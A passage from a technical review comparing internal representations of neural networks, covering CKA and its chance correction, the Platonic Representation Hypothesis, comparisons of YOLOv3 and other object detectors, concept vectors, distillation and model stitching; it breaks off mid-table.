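To check that the background colour was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled each image with the colour of its top-left pixel. Plain blue images activated the first network's block even more strongly than the photographs had, while plain white ones did not. The second network showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers left out the 10% of test images with the largest values, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

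A low CKA between two large networks may come from a few images that each network reacts to strongly, and may hide agreement on the rest. Training methods that weaken the block also made separate runs more alike, which supports this explanation. One such method penalizes any layer whose first principal component accounts for more than 20% of the variance, and it did not reduce accuracy. Starting from pre-trained weights also helped, though the largest network still had a block.

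This research mostly covers large networks trained on small datasets. A detector with a pre-trained backbone, trained on many thousands of street photographs, may have no block. An engineer can check by plotting the first principal components. If there is a block, frames from a tunnel or at night would be likely causes.

Wide and deep networks with the same overall accuracy also make different mistakes. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues found that wide ResNets did better on buildings and landscape features (74.9% against 74.6%), and deep ones on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%). These differences are tiny, but they are averages over dozens of networks of each kind and are too consistent to be chance.

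### Architecture and optimizer

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNets with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. Most of the networks were trained on JFT-300M, a set of about 300 million images. The researchers used 10,240 images for each comparison and corrected CKA for chance.

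The lower half of the ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the upper half resembled the next third, so the transformer needed fewer layers to reach similar representations. The transformer's final third was unlike any part of the ResNet, probably because these layers mainly process the class token, an extra vector that collects information for classification.

One reason for the difference is that a transformer can combine distant parts of the image from the first layer, whereas an early convolution combines only nearby parts. Each attention layer has several parallel units called heads. Some draw mostly on nearby patches, and others draw on patches across the whole image. Raghu and colleagues compared groups of heads from the transformer's first block with the early ResNet layers and found that groups were less similar to the ResNet the further away the patches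 they drew on.

The two designs also differ in how well they preserve position, which matters for drawing boxes. In the transformer's final block, the vector for an interior patch was most similar to the same patch of the input, while in the ResNet's final feature map, the vector at one position was about equally similar to patches across a wide area. This is partly because a ResNet classifier averages its features over all positions before it predicts the class. A transformer trained with the same averaging step also preserved position less well. Detectors like YOLOv3 do not average over positions, so their backbones may keep more information about position than classifiers of the same design.

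*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares networks only on information relevant to a classification task. It reports much higher similarity within families of networks, which have similar structures and training processes, than between families. The networks did not seem to converge on a single solution even though they were trained on the same dataset, and their similarity to each other was not significantly higher than the similarity between two monkeys.

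There is less evidence on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, mostly compared each layer with itself at different times in a single training run. They trained ResNet-18 and a vision transformer for up to 4,000 passes through the data, and for ResNet-18 they compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

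A network typically learned general features first, then memorized unusual or mislabelled images. Its representations kept changing even after it fitted the whole training set. The transitions between these phases were more abrupt with SGD than with Adam. They were also more abrupt in the transformer than in the ResNet, and the transformer's layers all changed at about the same time.

Once the ResNet trained with Adam had fitted all its training images, its first layer was more similar to its random starting state than to its state when the network did best on new images. Sharon and Dar used uncorrected CKA, but width can't explain the result because they compared the same layer each time. Two copies of a detector trained for different lengths of time could therefore differ even in their first layer. The best evidence on how training settings affect agreement between separate networks is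 still Morcos and colleagues' finding that networks cluster by learning rate.

### Training data and objective

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs but a hundred classes. The two groups had similar early layers on test images from either dataset, but their later layers differed more. The CKA scores are uncorrected, but untrained networks of the same design provide a rough baseline, and the trained networks were much less similar to them than to each other. This baseline can vary between experiments, since Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of trained and untrained networks.

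Early layers also need less data. Raghu and colleagues trained transformers on part of JFT-300M and compared them with one trained on all of it. With 3% of the images, the lower layers were already very similar to those of the transformer trained on the full dataset. The higher layers needed much more data to become as similar, especially in the larger model.

More data doesn't always bring two networks closer together, however. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied networks that learn the same rule from separate, noisy datasets. For a simple network without ReLU, they derived the correlation ρ between the features of two such networks:

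ρ = S/(S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

ρ = αS/(S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

Here S is the ratio of signal to noise in the training targets, and α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input features.

| Examples per input feature (α) | ρ when S = 1 | ρ when S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Near α = 1, the correlation falls to 0. At this point, called the interpolation threshold, the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly, including the noise. Its features largely reflect the noise in its own dataset, which the other network was not trained on.

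Umar and Laio found a similar pattern in convolutional networks. They trained two copies with the same starting weights on separate parts of CIFAR-10, and measured how well an image's nearest neighbour in one network predicts its neighbours in the other. Agreement fell as they randomized more of the labels, and was lowest near the interpolation threshold. Agreement did not track accuracy on new images. In the simpler networks, groups with equal test error differed in how much their members agreed. Cleaner labels should therefore make two detectors more alike, but their agreement would not show how well they detect objects.

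*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tests whether models that look alike on one set of images also look alike on another. For example, networks A and B might be more similar than A and C on photographs of animals, but less similar on photographs of streets. The study finds that the training objective is a crucial factor in how consistent such comparisons are. Similarity also corresponds to models' behaviour on a task more closely on some datasets than on others, and most closely on datasets that cover a single domain. An engineer comparing traffic-sign detectors should therefore compare them on street images rather than on a general collection like ImageNet.

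### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these differences shrink as models improve, and that deep networks are converging on one representation. Part of their evidence is that vision models and language models agree more on the distances between items as the models get larger. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal world behind appearances.

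Their scores were not corrected for model size. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with the shuffling method that corrects for width and for picking the best of many layer pairs. They used 1,024 images with matching text, and 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. The number of features per item ranged from 0.19 to 8. If all the features were independent, chance alone would give two layers a CKA of 0.16 at 0.19 features per item and 0.89 at 8. Chance scores are lower for real features, but they still favour larger models.

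The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the capability of the language model.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After the correction, CKA no longer rose systematically with model size, while neighbour overlap still did. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on the distances between close neighbours, showed no agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near one another. They present this as a refinement, because two models with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but not the other way round. They found the same pattern between video and language models.

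Every pair in this test combined a language model with an image or video model, so the correction does not show that two image networks differ in overall geometry. Comparing two convolutional networks trained on the same photographs is a much easier test. Nguyen et al. and Raghu et al. both corrected for chance and still found substantial CKA between separate image networks.

You and colleagues object that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. This comparison is global but ignores the lengths of the links. All 204 pairs agreed more than chance would predict, and the results had a rank correlation of 0.97 with neighbour overlap, so convergence is not limited to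 close neighbours.

They then also required the distances to match. Each shared neighbour or link counts as exp(−|log(a/b)|/τ), where a and b are its lengths in the two models after scaling. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link counts as 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01.

| τ | Neighbour score retained | Link score retained |
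|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A drop is inevitable because stricter settings give less credit for the same mismatch. The figures for τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 are about what we would expect if matching lengths typically differed by 10% to 20%, so the distances are not very different. The advantage of more capable models also faded as the test became stricter, which is stronger evidence against convergence in distances than the drop itself.

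*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about, and so risks mistaking spurious correlation for real representation. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. If a feature responds both to stop signs and to the poles beneath them, it is unclear whether it represents "stop sign", "pole" or "either one". Two detectors could agree perfectly on which street images are near one another because both respond to poles. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations to perform a task.

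## What comparisons of object detectors have found

Two studies from 2023 compare the internal features of object detectors in detail. Ljungqvist and colleagues used linear CKA to compare copies of YOLOv3 trained on photographs or video-game images. Mikriukov and colleagues compared how three detectors of different designs respond to human concepts such as "hair" and "legs". Other work trains one detector to imitate another's features, which gives evidence on whether more similar features lead to better detection.

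### YOLOv3 trained on photographs and on a video game

Ljungqvist and colleagues trained a "real" detector on photographs from Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD), a large collection of dashboard images, and a "game" detector on synthetic images from the game Grand Theft Auto V. They also trained a "frozen" detector on the synthetic images, but kept its backbone weights fixed so that only the later layers could learn. All three predicted the same five classes: person, cycle, car, bus and truck.

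The real detector had a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.43 on BDD test photographs and 0.44 on synthetic images. The other two each had an mAP of 0.12 on the photographs and 0.89 on the synthetic images.

Ljungqvist and colleagues then ran 200 BDD test photographs through the detectors and compared each layer with the same layer of another detector. Between the real detector and either of the others, CKA was above 0.9 in the first 13 layers and above 0.7 up to about layer 37. It then varied more but stayed fairly high through layer 61. In layers 62 to 85, most of which have the coarsest feature maps, it was below 0.35. At the three detection layers, which output the boxes and classes, it was between 0.05 and 0.2.

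The table shows the mean CKA for each pair of detectors. The two numbers are for seeds 0 and 1, and "head" includes the neck.

| Detectors compared | Backbone | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Real and game | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.34, 0.30 |
| Real and frozen | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.29, 0.31 |
| Game and frozen | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.61, 0.65 |

The frozen detector's backbone still has the ImageNet weights that all three started with, so its similarity to the real detector's backbone measures how much training on BDD changed the backbone, and its similarity to the game detector's measures the same for the synthetic images. By this measure, training on BDD changed the backbone more. The real backbone was also about as similar to the game backbone as to the frozen one, so most of the difference between real and game may come from what the real detector learned on BDD. However, all the test images came from BDD, where the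 changes from training on BDD are most likely to show.

*Proper Reuse of Image Classification Features Improves Object Detection* (2022) suggests that whether freezing the backbone lowers accuracy depends on the rest of the detector. With a standard neck, freezing a ResNet-101 backbone lowered mAP from 48.6 to 42.1 (on a scale of 0 to 100). With NAS-FPN, a more powerful neck, mAP was 49.0 without freezing and 49.1 with it. A detector can therefore work well with an image classifier's backbone features unchanged, and two detectors built on the same frozen backbone would have identical backbone features whatever their later layers had learned.

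Some of the high CKA scores in YOLOv3 come from how its layers are connected. CKA had local peaks at the shortcut layers. It also rose at layers 86 and 98 in the neck because these contain copies of the output of backbone layers 61 and 36, so those two peaks are not evidence that the necks compute similar features.

Ljungqvist and colleagues compared every layer with every other, and a chart of the results divided into regions that roughly matched the resolutions of the feature maps. They did not find the long runs of nearly identical layers that Nguyen and colleagues had found in large classifiers, probably because the detectors' training sets were large.

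### Chance agreement in the YOLOv3 scores

Ljungqvist and colleagues give the ordinary formula for linear CKA, which does not correct for chance. With 200 images, the correction could matter a lot. Two unrelated layers, each with p independent features of equal variance, would score about p/(p + 201).

The images in this comparison were 32×32 pixels, so the first layer gives 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 features. Each detection layer has 3 × (4 + 1 + 5) = 30 channels because there are five classes. The table shows the measured score between the real and game detectors alongside the chance score.

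| Layer | Features per image | Chance CKA for independent features | Measured CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first convolution) | 32,768 | 0.99 | Above 0.9 |
| 1 (1st downsampling) | 16,384 | 0.99 | Above 0.9 |
| 5 (2nd) | 8,192 | 0.98 | Above 0.9 |
| 12 (3rd) | 4,096 | 0.95 | Above 0.9 |
| 62 (5th) | 1,024 | 0.84 | Below 0.35 |
| 82 (coarse detection layer) | 30 | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| 94 (middle detection layer) | 120 | 0.37 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
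| 106 (fine detection layer) | 480 | 0.70 | 0.05 to 0.2 |

If the features were independent and had equal variance, chance agreement would fall from 0.99 at the first layer to 0.84 at layer 62, so part of the measured fall with depth may be an artefact. But the measured scores at layers 62, 94 and 106 are far below the chance scores in the table, so the features in those layers can't meet both conditions.

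Real activations score lower because they vary together. Neighbouring positions cover much the same part of the image, and many channels rise and fall with its overall brightness, so a photograph taken at night can shift thousands of values at once. If both layers have the same effective number of dimensions D (the participation ratio), the average score for shuffled images is D/199. A D of 20 would give 0.10, and a D of 60 would give 0.30. At layer 62, a CKA of 0.3 would therefore be clear agreement if D were 20, but no better than chance if D were 60.

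The correction could make the fall in scores with depth steeper. Suppose D is 5 in the first layer, where brightness dominates, and 40 in layer 62. Chance would then add only about 0.03 to the first score but 0.20 to the second. Checking whether the bias understates or exaggerates the fall requires the activations, which can be used to compute debiased CKA or to recompute the scores with the images shuffled.

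A corrected score above zero would still not show that the detectors had learned the same thing. Ljungqvist and colleagues cite Kornblith and colleagues, who compared trained classifiers with untrained ones and found a CKA of about 0.8 at the first layer, falling to nearly 0 at the last. Comparing a trained YOLOv3 with an untrained one in the same way would show how much of the 0.9 in the early layers comes from the shared images and the architecture.

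### Shared starting weights and very small images

The high scores in the backbone are also weak evidence that separate training runs agree, because the backbones started from the same ImageNet weights. Ljungqvist and colleagues note that these pretrained weights remained dominant even after further training, but they doubt that this explains why the first 13 layers agree more than the rest of the backbone. It could explain part of the difference if training changed the early layers less than the late ones.

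Ljungqvist and colleagues used the same seed for both detectors in each pair in the table of means, so that differences would come mostly from the training images. The heads therefore also started from identical weights, which should have made them more alike and makes their low scores more striking. The table doesn't include a pair of detectors trained on the same photographs from different seeds, so it is hard to say whether 0.3 is low for two heads.

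They also compared detectors trained with different seeds. The early layers of the real and synthetic-trained detectors no longer scored close to 1, while the last layers scored higher than before. They describe this as variation between seeds, but the seed cannot change the weights of a frozen backbone. Batch normalization could explain a small part of the difference, because its stored averages can change even when the weights do not. But two detectors with frozen backbones that train on the same images should end up with nearly the same averages, so something else may have differed between the two comparisons.

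Detectors can be made truly independent by training each one from random weights. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) did this on COCO and found that the detectors caught up with pretrained ones when trained long enough. *Understanding the Effects of Pre-Training for Object Detectors via Eigenspectrum* (2019) compares the number of dimensions that feature maps use in the two kinds of detector, to test whether the detectors end up similar inside. This comparison can reveal differences but can't confirm agreement, because two layers can use the same number of dimensions for unrelated features.

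Some comparisons are useful because the networks share a starting point. *FedCKA* (2026) applies CKA to networks for 3D perception in driving, which several participants train together without pooling their data. Each participant compares its locally trained network with the previous shared one, layer by layer, and uses the scores to decide which layers to send back. The scores measure how much a layer has changed in one round of training, much as the comparison with the frozen detector does for YOLOv3.

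Objects in the 32×32 images are also probably too small for a detector trained on 416×416 images to recognize. The average labelled object in BDD is about 120×105 pixels in a 1280×720 photograph, but only about 3×5 pixels in a 32×32 one, a size at which few people could recognize a cyclist. The low scores at the detection layers may therefore show how the heads differ when they have little to detect.

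In layers 62 to 81, the feature map of such an image is a single position, so a 3×3 filter there applies one weight to real data and the other eight to padding. Ljungqvist and colleagues repeated the comparison for most of the network at 64×64 and 128×128 pixels, where these maps are 2×2 and 4×4, and found a similar pattern. The single position alone therefore does not explain the dip in these layers. But even at 128×128, the average object is only about 12×19 pixels.

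A repeat of the study could use full-size images, because linear CKA needs only the 200×200 table of dot products for each layer. A program can build this table a few channels at a time, without keeping all the activations in memory.

### Concepts in three different detectors

CKA gives one score for a whole layer, so it can't show whether two detectors both respond to heads or wheels. Mikriukov and colleagues tested for such shared responses in three detectors trained on COCO with different backbones: YOLOv5s (DarkNet), SSD (VGG) and Faster R-CNN (MobileNetV3).

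*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains that researchers can't directly compare concept vectors from different networks, so they first have to translate the concepts into a common space, such as the image itself. Mikriukov and colleagues do this in two ways.

The first method uses the maps from ICE that show where in an image each concept appears. Mikriukov and colleagues scale each map to values from 0 to 1, enlarge it to a fixed size and mark every pixel above 0.25. They then compare the marked areas, or masks, of concept i in one network and concept j in the other:

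UCSᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ |Mᵢᵏ ∩ Mⱼᵏ| / |Mᵢᵏ ∪ Mⱼᵏ|

UCS stands for unsupervised concept similarity, N is the number of test images, and Mᵢᵏ is the mask of concept i on image k. If the "hair" mask covers 400 pixels in YOLOv5s and 500 in SSD, with 300 pixels in common, the score for that image is 300/600 = 0.5.

The second method uses TCAV to find a concept vector for "legs", for example, in a layer of each network, and measures how closely each test image's pooled feature vector points in that direction. It then checks whether the same images score high in both networks:

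SFSS = (1/M) Σᵢ corrₖ(cos(vᵢ, xₖ), cos(wᵢ, yₖ))

SFSS stands for supervised feature space similarity, and M is the number of concepts. The vectors vᵢ and wᵢ represent concept i in the two networks, while xₖ and yₖ are the features of image k. The correlation runs over all test images. If three images have cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in one network and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 in the other, the correlation is 1, because adding the same amount to every cosine doesn't change it. SFSS is close to Harvey and colleagues' suggestion to compare the outputs of a linear readout for a few chosen properties.

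Mikriukov and colleagues first applied ICE to CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and extracted five concepts per layer. In the best-matching layers, each concept in one detector had exactly one counterpart in each of the others. They named these concepts "hair", "upper face", "lower face", "neck" and "background". COCO's training boxes mark whole people, so the detectors had learned to separate parts of the face without boxes for them.

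Mikriukov and colleagues found a weaker match between detectors when they extracted ten concepts from COCO photographs of people. Some of the concepts made no sense to a human observer, and some had no counterpart in another detector. The most similar concepts included ones they recognized as "legs", "head" and "background". They attribute these results to the variety of the images, since a photograph may show only some of the concepts, and recommend more uniform image collections for this kind of test.

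But uniform images also make agreement easier. In CelebA portraits, the hair is nearly always at the top and the neck at the bottom, so two masks could overlap well even if neither network responded to the individual picture. Comparing the masks for two different portraits would show how much of the overlap comes from this shared layout. Even unrelated masks overlap by chance, with an expected score of about 0.33 if each covers half of the image and about 0.11 if each covers a fifth.

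Mikriukov and colleagues also chose the best layers after inspecting the results, which makes a good match more likely. They report no baseline from untrained networks. Even random filters respond differently to dark hair, skin and a plain background, so ICE might find some of the same regions in an untrained network.

### Layers at the same relative depth

The second method showed where in each network the concepts match. Mikriukov and colleagues used four face concepts from CelebA and three body concepts from COCO ("legs", "head" and "torso"), and tested them on 200 COCO photographs. Layers of YOLOv5s and SSD were most alike at about the same relative depth, such as halfway through each backbone. Nguyen and colleagues had found the same pattern in classifiers of different depths. An engineer looking for the "head" concept in a new detector can therefore start at the relative depth where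 it appeared in the old one.

Face concepts gave higher scores than body concepts and matched over a wider range of layers. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest this is because parts of a face are simpler than parts of a body.

Faster R-CNN was the exception to the pattern. Its MobileNetV3 backbone had two regions, one near the start and one in the middle, where the layers resembled the same layers of the other detectors. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to MobileNetV3's building blocks, called inverted residual blocks, which may carry information further through the network. Faster R-CNN was also the only two-stage detector in the study, so confirming this explanation would require testing a two-stage detector with a different backbone.

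The comparisons used one trained network per architecture. If two copies of YOLOv5s trained with different seeds differed as much as YOLOv5s and SSD do, architecture would explain little of the difference between YOLOv5s and SSD.

The choice of concepts may also have influenced the results. Mikriukov and colleagues made their labelled examples by cutting out image patches that ICE had found in YOLOv5s, and placed the body-part patches on a background of random noise. The test therefore included only concepts that YOLOv5s already separated well, and excluded any that SSD and Faster R-CNN shared but YOLOv5s lacked. Mining examples from each detector would remove this bias.

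### How reliable a concept vector is

Even in a single detector, training the concept classifier twice can give two different vectors. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) measure stability by multiplying separability by consistency. Separability is how well the vectors distinguish the concept from other concepts, measured by the mean F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses. Consistency is the mean cosine similarity between vectors from repeated training. For example, a separability of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.5 give a stability of 0.45.

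Tests on six classifiers and detectors found that using pooling to reduce the number of dimensions in concept vectors can make them more stable. The variation within one detector is also a useful baseline for comparisons between detectors. A low SFSS between YOLOv5s and SSD is weak evidence that the two detectors represent "legs" differently if two "legs" vectors from YOLOv5s agree no better with each other.

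A single vector can also hide differences within a concept. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) computed a separate vector for each image that shows a concept and examined how these vectors cluster. They studied six networks, including DETR, a detector that uses a transformer. They found that a network can split one human concept into several, such as nearby and distant cars, and that different concepts can overlap. In an early layer of DETR, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks were partly mixed.

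Ordinary concept vectors average over these groups. According to the same paper, 50 to 100 training images are enough to average out the smaller ones. Two detectors could therefore have closely matching "car" vectors even if only one of them represented distant cars as a separate group.

An earlier study, *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021), gives some evidence that size matters less for body parts than for cars. Schwalbe trained concept vectors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object, and in the classifiers AlexNet and VGG16. The vectors worked about equally well for people at different distances, after she adjusted for her score penalizing errors on small objects more. This doesn't contradict the result for cars, because one vector can separate both near and distant examples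 from the background even if the two groups' activations are far apart.

Schwalbe's concept vectors marked body parts much better in Mask R-CNN than in the two classifiers. But Mask R-CNN was also the largest network, received larger images and was trained on COCO, the source of the test images, so this result doesn't show that detectors represent object parts better than classifiers do. Schwalbe also compared the concept vectors within each network. The vectors for hands were close to those for arms, and the vectors for feet to those for legs, while those for eyes were the furthest from the rest. Comparing such relations across networks would avoid having to match channels, as RSA does with relations between images.

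### Images made for one detector and shown to another

Cao and Johnson tested whether detectors rely on the same visual cues. They synthesized images from Faster R-CNN for 1,000 sets of classes and boxes from COCO, then ran Faster R-CNN and three other detectors on the images. Average precision, out of 100, was 94.8 for Faster R-CNN, 86.1 for Mask R-CNN, 75.1 for FCOS and 74.6 for RetinaNet.

An image that was effectively noise to the other detectors would have scored close to 0, so the four detectors must respond to many of the same patterns. Mask R-CNN probably scored highest of the others because it extends Faster R-CNN. All four used a ResNet-50 backbone with a feature pyramid as the neck. If they also started from the same ImageNet weights, as detectors usually do, part of the agreement may come from those weights. A test with different backbones would be more informative, especially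 if one were a transformer, since the review *Architectural Insights into Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection* (2025) still lists finding representations shared by convolutional and transformer detectors as future work.

### Whether more similar features detect better

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a stronger "teacher", often by making their features more alike. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (*PKD*, 2022) compared features from the necks of different detectors and found that they differ in scale, especially between detectors of different types. Within one detector, a few channels and some resolutions had much larger values than the rest.

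These differences can affect performance. Cao and colleagues put the trained backbone and neck of GFL, a one-stage detector, under the head of FCOS and retrained the head, which raised mAP from 36.5 to 37.6. But when they put the backbone and neck of FCOS under the head of RetinaNet, mAP fell from 36.3 to 35.2, which they attribute to the difference in scale. Linear CKA would be unaffected by a change in the overall scale of a layer, but it would give the few dominant channels most of the weight.

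To avoid both problems, they rescale each channel to mean 0 and variance 1 and train the student to maximize the correlation between its features and the teacher's. This raised the score of a RetinaNet student with a ResNet-50 backbone from 37.4 to 40.8 mAP, the same as its larger teacher's. Closer agreement with a better detector's features can therefore improve a detector's accuracy, at least on average.

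Pham (2026), in *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation*, distilled a YOLO11s detector that saw clean BDD photographs into a student that saw degraded versions of the same photographs. Distillation improved detection overall, but the student missed some objects that an undistilled detector had found.

Pham then changed the student's features directly at a 256-channel layer and measured the effect on the detection loss L. If S is the feature map, D a change to it and α the size of the step, the benefit is

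L(S) − L(S + αD)

Suppose the student has the features (2, 1) at some position and the teacher has (4, 1). If the loss depends only on the second channel there, moving the student's features towards the teacher's makes them more similar but has no effect on detection. Raising the second channel could improve detection even though it moves the student away from the teacher.

Pham found something similar in the real detector. Some changes that did not point towards the teacher recovered lost objects much more often than random changes of the same size, without harming more of the objects that the student already detected. Those that lay more along directions to which the loss is sensitive tended to have a larger effect. The result held on new images and with RT-DETR-L, a transformer detector.

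The finding did not hold for changes that pointed directly toward the teacher's features, and it weakened for large steps. Pham tried to use it to train better students, but none of the new training methods reliably improved on ordinary distillation.

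## Testing whether one network can use another's features

Pham judged changes to a detector's features by their effect on detection, not by how similar they made the features to another detector's. Model stitching also uses performance to compare two networks. It joins the early layers of one to the late layers of the other and measures how much accuracy the combination loses.

### Cutting and joining two networks

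The test has four steps:

1. Cut both trained networks at a chosen layer. Keep the early layers of one (the front network) and the late layers of the other (the back network), and freeze their weights.
2. Join them with a 1×1 convolution, called the stitch.
3. Train only the stitch.
4. Compare the accuracy of the combination with that of the complete back network. The drop is the stitching penalty.

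Networks A and B from the section on training runs illustrate what the stitch has to do, because they compute the same thing with their channels swapped and rescaled. At one position, A outputs (3, 0) and B outputs (0, 6). A filter in B's next layer weights the two channels by 5 and 1, so its sum is 6 with B's features but would be 15 with A's. A stitch that swaps the channels and doubles the active one turns (3, 0) into (0, 6), which restores the sum to 6.

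The stitch is small because it combines only the channels at a single position. Between two 512-channel layers it has 512 × 512 + 512 = 262,656 weights, compared with about 4.7 million in the convolution that follows YOLOv3's 512-channel layer. It is meant to be flexible enough to translate features but too simple to compute new ones.

### Networks that stitch well

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Their back network was AlexNet, which has an error of 43% on ImageNet. The front networks had similar layouts but were trained on ImageNet, photographs of places, or both. The table shows the error of each combination on ImageNet.

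| Cut after convolutional layer | Front trained on ImageNet | On both | On places only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a trained stitching layer between the two networks, the error was above 99%. The first two layers were almost interchangeable regardless of the front network's training data, while the fifth depended much more on that data.

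Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched pairs of networks that differed only in their random initialization. They tested several architectures on CIFAR-10, including ResNets with 18 and 164 layers and a vision transformer. Stitching reduced accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. Results were similar when the two networks were trained on separate sets of images.

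In some of these experiments the penalty was small even though CKA was low. A ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, a method that learns features without labels, had a CKA of 0.35 to 0.9 with an ordinary ResNet-18, depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points. Chance agreement can't explain the low scores, because it only raises CKA. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the two networks differ mainly in directions that don't matter for classification. Such differences may also explain the low CKA that Nguyen and colleagues found between large ResNets with different seeds, since a few images dominated the score there.

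Stitching can even produce a network that is more accurate than the back network alone. This happened when the front network was trained on 25,000 images and the back network on 10,000. Front layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but not the other way round.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared two ways of finding the stitch. Task loss matching trains it on the output of the combined network, using either the true labels or the back network's own predictions. Direct matching ignores the output and looks for the matrix M that minimizes

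‖AM − B‖²

where A and B hold the two networks' features for the same images and positions. This is ordinary linear regression and needs no labels.

Two ResNet-20 networks with different random starts kept nearly all their accuracy at most layers when stitched together using task loss matching. Accuracy was lowest for stitches after the first convolution, where it still reached 80% of the back network's accuracy. Direct matching did well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

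Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched a network to itself. The stitch initially changed nothing, and they then trained it to lower the CKA between the original and altered features while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. For comparison, CKA averaged 0.92 between separately trained ResNets after stitching.

### Linear maps between different designs

McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, tested ten ImageNet classifiers with very different designs and between 5 million and 89 million parameters. From each network they took the feature vector (often called an embedding) just before the class scores. For each pair they fitted a linear map from one network's vectors to the other's, using 1.3 million training images without labels, and passed the mapped vectors to the second network's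 classifier.

The median change from the first network's own accuracy was −1.9%, and the worst was −11.6%. Features from PNASNet, the most accurate network, raised the accuracy of ResNet-v2-152's classifier from 78.7% to 82.5%. Features from an untrained PNASNet gave only about 5% accuracy at best, so most of the accuracy did not come from the map.

The same method worked on four face-recognition networks, some of which were trained on different sets of people. McNeely-White and colleagues fitted each map on 2,700 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person, then used it to judge whether two new photographs showed the same person. Accuracy fell by at most 1% with a map, but was close to chance without one. They also report using such a map to identify someone in one database from a named photograph in another, so withholding names from a database of face embeddings may not protect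 the people in it.

### What a successful stitch can hide

Good accuracy after stitching doesn't prove that the two networks have similar features. McNeely-White and colleagues show this for the last layer with a short proof. Let C_A and C_B be the matrices that turn each network's features into class scores. If the rows of C_B are independent, which requires at least as many features as classes, the map

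M = C_B⁺C_A

gives C_B M = C_A, where C_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of C_B. The combination therefore reproduces A's class scores exactly, whatever B's features are.

Suppose A's class scores are its two features, and B's are 2 times its first feature and 4 times its second. For an image with features (3, 1) in A, the map gives (1.5, 0.25), and B's classifier turns these into A's scores, 3 and 1. The calculation never uses B's own features for that image. The same problem would arise just before YOLOv3's coarse detection layer, which computes 255 outputs from 1,024 channels. If the rows of its weight matrix are linearly independent, a stitch there can reproduce another detector's raw output exactly. McNeely-White and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their maps to the features instead of the class scores.

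In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that in small ResNets, a late layer of the front network could often replace a much earlier layer of the back network with high accuracy. They suspect that the stitch produces features that happen to give the right answer, rather than recreating the ones the back network normally receives.

For example, suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two channels that normally hold (4, 2). A stitch that outputs (100, −94) gives the same sum, 6, so matching by task loss would not penalize it. Direct matching would, because the individual values are far from the originals.

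Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this explanation on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They first ran Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test and also checked how often each method rated a layer as most similar to itself. With eight layers to choose from, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Method | Same network | Separately trained networks |
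|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 35.3% |
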